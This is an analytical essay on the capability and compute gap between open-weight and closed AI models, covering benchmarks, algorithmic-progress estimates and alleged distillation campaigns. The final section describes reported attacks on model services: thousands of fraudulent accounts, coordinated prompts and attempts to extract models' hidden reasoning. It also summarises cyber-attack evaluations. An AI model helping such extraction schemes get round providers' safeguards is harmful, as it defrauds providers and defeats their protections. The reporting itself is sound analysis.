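Developers can also aim their training at a test they know. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, and thinks this is probably because open-weight developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Test problems that leak into the training data have a similar effect.

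Small models also lose factual recall before they lose skill at reasoning, as VibeThinker's scores suggest. Recall follows size so closely that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate a model's size from its answers alone, which would not be possible with mathematics scores. The estimates are rough. For four of Moonshot's Kimi models, each with 1 trillion parameters, they ranged from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion.

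*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the same unevenness in a newer open model with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. The model beats a mixture-of-experts model about 15 times its size on tests of command-line work and handling banking requests. It trails GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, on factual accuracy and reasoning over long texts.

### The same model on different tests

R1 equalled o1 on AIME 2024 but did much worse on unfamiliar puzzles. It scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1, less than half the score of o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it "did not actually catch up" on WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine learning tasks.

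The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a more recent open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine tests in mathematics, science, software engineering, abstract reasoning and cyber security. Two of the tests used problems that developers could not have trained on. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. On the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's testing, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, according to the comment under *How far behind are open models*.

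Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Zhipu AI, only on cyber attacks. It used 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, and several longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

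GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both did worse on the longer exercises. One is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber work even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

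On general tests, GLM-5.2 looks closer to the leaders. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and finds that GLM-5.2 matches a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When the leaders improve quickly, a model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker than the best one available.

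### How many months behind

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

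The measured lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test scores, and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule favors the open model. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The true lag may be longer still, since closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models.

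For each test, *How far behind are open models* measures the time between the first closed model passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and the first open model passing it. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, so the lag is 4.3 months for every score that o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 the first open one. Across 17 tests and about 110 scores, the lag in the spring of 2026 was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

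According to the comparison, the lag in real work is probably longer still, because developers train on the kinds of task that tests contain. But some of the extra lag on private tests may not be real. To protect their questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse. Developers of closed models also had some access to the problems in two of the private tests, which could have raised their scores early.

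80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, puts China's best models six and a half months behind America's across dozens of tests, but does not say where the figure comes from. The two newest measurements in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are close to that figure. One covers cyber security, where the leading open model was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, and the other covers reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

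| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open and closed models, combined index | 3 |
| *How far behind are open models* | spring 2026 | open and closed models, 9 public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | spring 2026 | open and closed models, 8 private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, 9 tests | 8 |
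| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open and closed models, combined index | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | two Chinese models and closed models, cyber attacks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | open and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | open and closed models, cyber security | 6–7 |
| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

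The shortest lags come from public tests and from Epoch AI's lenient rule. On tests that developers could not easily train for, six to eight months is a better estimate.

The trend in the gap is less clear. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. In cyber security, AISI found that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to four to seven months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The results also don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

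A model that trails by half a year can still do serious harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its parameters ten days later. It probably has the strongest claim of any open-weight model so far to match the leading models broadly. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best American models then on sale, at building web pages and other user interfaces.

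K3 ranks slightly lower on broader measures. Taboga reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at release. It ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Only Fable 5 did better on a test of long office projects that end in a spreadsheet, memo or presentation.

Cyber security was again the weak point. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together before Moonshot published the parameters, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest leading models. The tests included ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels.

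*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) gives more weight to what the models can do for paying users. It argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. This is compatible with the cyber results, because K3 may be good enough for routine programming while remaining well behind on the hardest tasks.

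Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) wrote that K3 might rival the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost". For users, the fraction was large. K3 charged about half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrote about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, twice the median for other models. Taboga compares the total bills for those tests:

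| Model | Cost of running the tests in dollars |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | 712 |

K3 therefore cost users 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was the slowest of these models. None of these prices is evidence about training compute, because a developer can charge less for a model that costs little to run or can accept a smaller margin.

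K3's design gives a better idea of the compute. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the active ones at 104 billion, with 16 of 896 experts working on each token. Pre-training then takes

6 × 104 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token

K3 takes 2.8 times as much training compute per token as DeepSeek-V3. Training it on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on 30 trillion would take 1.9 × 10²⁵. These totals are only illustrative, because a model's size doesn't determine how much text its developer trained it on. They also leave out reinforcement learning and earlier experiments. Even the lower total is nearly three times V3's, so K3 is poor evidence that a follower can approach the leaders with less and less compute.

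### What a lag reveals about compute

A lag in months tells us how soon someone else will have an ability. It doesn't tell us how much compute they will need, since a follower could use the same amount as the leader half a year later. To learn anything about compute, one has to compare the compute estimates themselves. Epoch AI lists them for some of the models in its index:

| Model | Release | Training compute in FLOP | Index score |
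|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months, using an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after almost six months, using an eleventh of the compute. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 after six and a half months, using about 1/86 of the compute. Kimi K2.5's lags behind GPT-5 and Grok 4 were nearly equal, but the compute ratios differed by a factor of more than seven.

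Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and it has suggested elsewhere that xAI used compute inefficiently, so the 86-fold ratio is probably due more to Grok 4 than to Kimi K2.5. The ratios of eight and eleven are more believable measures of how much compute followers save. They fit the tenfold gap that Epoch AI estimated between R1 and o1, and they apply to a broad index instead of a single test.

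The reverse inference, from a gap in compute to a lag in months, also fails. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and that researchers would expect China to be 13 months behind from that gap alone. The actual lag is about half as long, partly because of distillation from American models. The ratio also covers all AI computing in each country, much of which serves users instead of training new models.

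The models that set these lags come from Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are companies with large computing budgets rather than small groups, though the American leaders have far more computing power. After K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly planning a stock market listing at a value of about $30 billion, according to Taboga. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3, Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 4.9 million chip hours, or about $10 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, excluding experiments and salaries.

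A small group can download the finished model and run it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. That finding is about the hardware needed to run the models, which their developers trained on much larger machines.

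## How fast the required compute falls, and who gains

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with an eleventh of the training compute, but it also came out almost six months later. By then, some of that saving may have been open to every developer. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. (Epoch AI thinks the name is a little misleading, since better data counts towards it as well as better algorithms.) The usual formula is

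C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

C₀ is the training compute a result took at first, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which the required compute shrinks each year. If g is 3, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The requirement has fallen to a tenth when gᵗ = 10, which happens after

t = 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

If the compute needed to match a given result falls by a factor of g each year, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if it is 6, 0.8 years if it is 16 and 0.6 years if it is 60. Researchers have published estimates of g across that whole range.

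### How researchers estimate g

Estimating g requires the training compute, release date and some measure of ability for many models, not just two. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. If the required compute fell eightfold every three months, g would be about 4,000. Most of the eightfold gap must come from differences between the two companies rather than from three months of progress.

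One way to estimate how fast the required compute falls is to choose a score, pick out each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. On the median line, the required compute falls by a factor of 16 per year. An average that gives some scores more weight, based on the author's judgement, is about 60. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at perhaps 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

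Each line depends on only a handful of models, so the results are noisy. Some of the lines Epoch AI found implied a g of 30,000. In the discussion under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author considered whether a few odd models drove the result, and replied that three of the index scores did not involve those models and still gave values of 16 to 26.

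The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 38 tests into one capability scale, the basis of Epoch AI's index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Better methods and data reduce the training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If their quality, b, rises by Δb in a year, the required compute falls by a factor of g = e^(Δb ÷ k), where k is the gain in capability from more compute. The central estimates are k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, so g = e^1.77, or about 6. At that rate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute.

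Measuring k is difficult because developers have increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell which raised the scores. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring k within families of models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The three families gave a g of about 5, 4 and 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

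### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and found that the required compute halved every eight months, which makes g 2.8. The paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the estimate, and Ho has since accepted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

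*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists the eight-month halving time alongside two later figures that are close to the estimate of about 3. One is a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other is an estimate of about 3 from a 2025 paper, *The Price of Progress*. That paper uses the falling price of running models rather than training compute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

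Newer estimates are higher partly because some of them include post-training. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess of g for all training was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute five years later. The newer model's much better score on MMLU implies a g of 2 to 5.

| Estimate | What it covers | g | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
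|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | most efficient models, without distilled ones | 9 (3–40) | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | all training, best guess | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 |
| MIRI, 2025, median | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 0.8 |
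| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 0.6 |

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. A frontier estimate measures how much of the improvement in the most capable models of each period came from something other than compute. A catch-up estimate measures how much compute others later need to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached. These followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models.

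Distillation can make catch-up look very fast, because the student's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At a g of 3, ordinary progress would take over three years to achieve the same reduction. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for this reason. Some of the measured catch-up probably also comes from training towards the tests, which raises scores more than general ability.

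The higher estimates are still useful for judging how soon a follower can reach a known result with everything now available to it. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2025 estimate of 6, agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up progress. But a g of 16 or 60 would be far too high for a developer who has to reach that level without a stronger model to learn from.

### Savings that grow with scale

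The formula with a single g assumes that required compute falls equally fast at every level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to find the inventions responsible for the 2024 paper's total, a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

Small experiments came nowhere near that total. As described under pre-training, removing modern components from a small language model showed a combined saving of 7.9-fold. New activation functions (the simple curves applied inside the network) and new ways of encoding a token's position helped a little, while the usual schedules for changing the step size during training hardly differed. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6) brings the total to

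7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. So the researchers trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes: the Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

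The saving grows because the Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute rises. Suppose the old design's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.06 and the new one's to C^−0.10. For the new design to match the old one, it needs compute proportional to C^0.6, so the saving grows as C^0.4. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the saving by 2.5. (These exponents are made up, to keep the sum simple.)

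Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with a version that lacked most of the changes made since 2017. The two lines were almost parallel, so those changes save about the same share of compute at any size.

They found one more saving that depends on scale, this time by calculation. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. It recommended too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, and the error would have cost more as budgets grew. At the compute levels of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in this analysis, the whole account is

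352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The 2024 paper's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the estimate, and better data could explain some of the difference.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, which rests on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level at which the 352-fold saving applies. A small error in the slope would greatly change that number. It is also uncertain how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule, and researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs.

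If the paper is right, small developers gained much less from algorithmic progress than the average suggests. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paper's rates of improvement as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At those rates, the required compute would fall tenfold in 5.7 years at small scale and 2.5 years at the frontier. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives a rate of about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

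However, the "small" scale here, 10¹⁶ operations, is far below what even a small company can use. An H800 chip running at the speed DeepSeek reached would do that many in half a minute. VibeThinker-1.5B took 3,900 chip hours, or as much as 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within a factor of three of the 2023 level in the calculation. A group training at that scale already gets most of the Transformer's advantage. It is more likely to miss the next such invention, because a method that helps only in large runs may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in the small runs the group can do.

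Because of scale dependence, g also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison there is no annual progress. A large g measured against old models therefore does not guarantee further compute savings on current ones.

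### How much developers differ

Even at one date and one scale, some developers need much less compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They fitted

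ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer, which keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period and captures progress that all developers share. The developer term is the "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to each model. The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

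Dividing any of the other terms by β gives the equivalent difference in compute as a power of ten. For Microsoft, this is 1.407 ÷ 0.789 = 1.78, so its models scored as if they had used about 60 (10^1.78) times as much compute as those of small developers. Nvidia's advantage was 61-fold and DeepSeek's only 2.3-fold. The period term is equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute between the first and last of three periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But nearly all of that rise came between the first two periods, so it is a poor basis for an annual rate.

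Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains 14%. Almost half is specific to the individual model. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Compute matters far more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compare Llama 2 70B, the highest scorer of the first period at 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, the highest scorer of the last at 84.6%. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The researchers conclude that a developer without access to very large amounts of compute is unlikely to stay at the frontier.

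The exact share attributed to compute depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the number, and the paper uses an outside estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If the real number were ten times smaller, compute would account for about 2.1 points of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds, instead of 2.9. The paper's figure exceeds the total rise because GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient, and an inflated compute estimate would make it look that way. Leaving out all the models with estimates from that source did not change the main finding, so compute probably does account for most of the improvement among top models, though less than the headline figure.

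The differences between developers are also open to question:

- The developer term includes anything a company does differently, and Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and data sets among the possible ingredients. Epoch AI names Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can do. If a stronger model wrote that data, part of Microsoft's 60-fold advantage is someone else's compute.
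- The baseline is a group of small developers, many of whom were not trying to lead. Between the best and worst of the large companies, the gap is about 27-fold.
- For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the statistical error is almost as large as the estimated advantage. DeepSeek's is uncertain too, and the sample leaves out reasoning models such as R1.
- A company that trains towards MMLU-Pro will look efficient. On a set of hard mathematics problems, which are easy to train for, the spread within companies was 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

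Small models show the largest savings. Among the major developers, the compute of the smallest model to pass a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure compares Google's Flan-UL2 with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training it further. The figure excludes the larger model's compute.

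### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer, including the one with the largest budget, reach a higher level for the same money.

Suppose a leading laboratory can spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a model, a second company 10²⁵ and a university group 10²³. The laboratory has just trained a model with a new ability, using all 10²⁶ FLOP. If g is 6 and nobody's budget changes, the second company can train a model with that ability after 1.3 years and the university group after 3.9 years. By then, the laboratory's 10²⁶ FLOP will do what would have taken 10²⁹ at the start, so it will be as far ahead of the other two as before.

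Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in money, so their measure also counts cheaper chips. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. If g is 3, the cost of a result falls by a factor of 4.2 a year and reaches a tenth after 1.6 years, while the required compute takes 2.1 years to fall that far. They cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

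The leader loses its advantage when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so anyone can catch up in that task, and no amount of compute gives a meaningful lead. Some of the mathematics tests in the previous sections are close to such a ceiling. Cyber attacks are still far from one, and open models trail by more on the hardest cyber exercises than on those mathematics tests.

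Other factors mostly favour large developers. They have raised their spending faster than small ones, and they now keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. However, when a large developer publishes a model's parameters, others get its abilities without training anything. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers and then spread, as useful ones do.

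### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. The lab could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs, but any of these would close the gap only if it helped the lab more than the leaders.

Epoch AI concludes that inventing better methods probably favours the leading laboratories, because testing ideas takes compute. A literature review by a University of Chicago group, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Leading laboratories can also pay more. Junior researchers earn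 about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Scarce compute does give a laboratory a reason to take risks on efficient designs, as DeepSeek did with its compressed attention memory, and a failed attempt wastes less compute in a small run than in a large one.

Copying a method takes less work than discovering it, but it still takes time. Even a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The copy may also be worse. RoseTTAFold, the academic program that came close to AlphaFold 2, scored about 80% compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half the compute. Since the leaders also read the followers' papers, Epoch AI doubts that copying could offset a tenfold gap. This seems right for a race between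 current models, but it matters less to someone who only wants to repeat last year's result.

Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps developers who are behind. Epoch AI expects the several-fold compute saving described under distillation to narrow their gap with the leaders but not close it. Leaders can limit the benefit by not releasing their best models.

The lags in the previous section offer a rough check on this conclusion. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the average for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and that g is 6. The leaders' effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, then grows about 25-fold a year. A follower that is always ten times behind, with equally good methods, would trail by

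log(10) ÷ log(25) ≈ 0.72 years

or almost nine months. Open models trail by about four months on Epoch AI's index, which is the lag one would expect from a threefold gap. On tests that developers cannot easily train for, the lag is six to eight months, equivalent to a gap of five- to ninefold.

Followers seem to close part of a tenfold gap, and more of it on public tests. That fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in general use. But the result depends heavily on g. If g is 10 instead of 6, a lag of eight months implies a twelvefold gap, and the followers' shortcuts would have gained them nothing on the harder tests.

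## Distillation from closed models at industrial scale

DeepSeek trained smaller models on text from its own model, R1, so it needed nobody's permission. But the strongest models to learn from are usually closed, meaning people can use them only through a service run by the developer or a partner. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of secretly collecting millions of outputs from closed models to train competing ones. If the accusations are true, part of the computation that the Chinese developers appear to have avoided was done on the leading developers' chips.

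### What Anthropic, OpenAI and American agencies allege

Anthropic published the first detailed count of such distillation on 23 February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with its model Claude. MiniMax had over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek only about 150,000. According to Anthropic, all three targeted Claude's particular strengths, such as programming and using software tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning when no program can check an answer.

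Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it. In Senate testimony in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) carefully called the 16 million exchanges interactions "that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts".

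Two other American developers had made similar complaints earlier in February. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI, in a memo to a House committee, accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Google said it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger. The company accused seven Chinese developers, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists these counts among others:

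| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | June–July | 56,000 |

DeepSeek had eighty times as many exchanges in those two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's requests came from over 3,500 accounts. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), the requests all contained the same fixed prompt, which Anthropic took as proof of a single coordinated effort.

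Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives the June count as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September count covers an overlapping period but has five times as many exchanges from a seventh as many accounts. It isn't clear how to reconcile the two, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts.

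Some of the exchanges probably produced no training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build training systems and to research model design. It says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

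Part of the advisory does not fit the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3. All three came out after R1, GPT-5 by seven months. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the models that became famous for their low cost.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollar figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does omit that cost, but buying the data would probably have added little. Anthropic's expensive Fable model costs 50 dollars per million output tokens, according to Exame. At that price, the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1 would cost 200,000 dollars. The larger omission is the compute used to train the teacher model, which can't be worked out from the price of its outputs.

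The agencies say that "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 went into Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in mid-July, so Fable's outputs can only have influenced the last weeks of K3's training. Anthropic's September report includes only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class. Infobae reports that Zhipu AI tried Fable and gave up because its defences were too strong. If Zhipu's attempt was the one case, the agencies must have other evidence about Moonshot.

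OpenAI's claims are more modest. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI is unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group, and did not publish a success rate. If every request had yielded 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 million, or 2% of the text needed to distil R1. That could still be useful, since the s1 project trained on only 1,000 traces.

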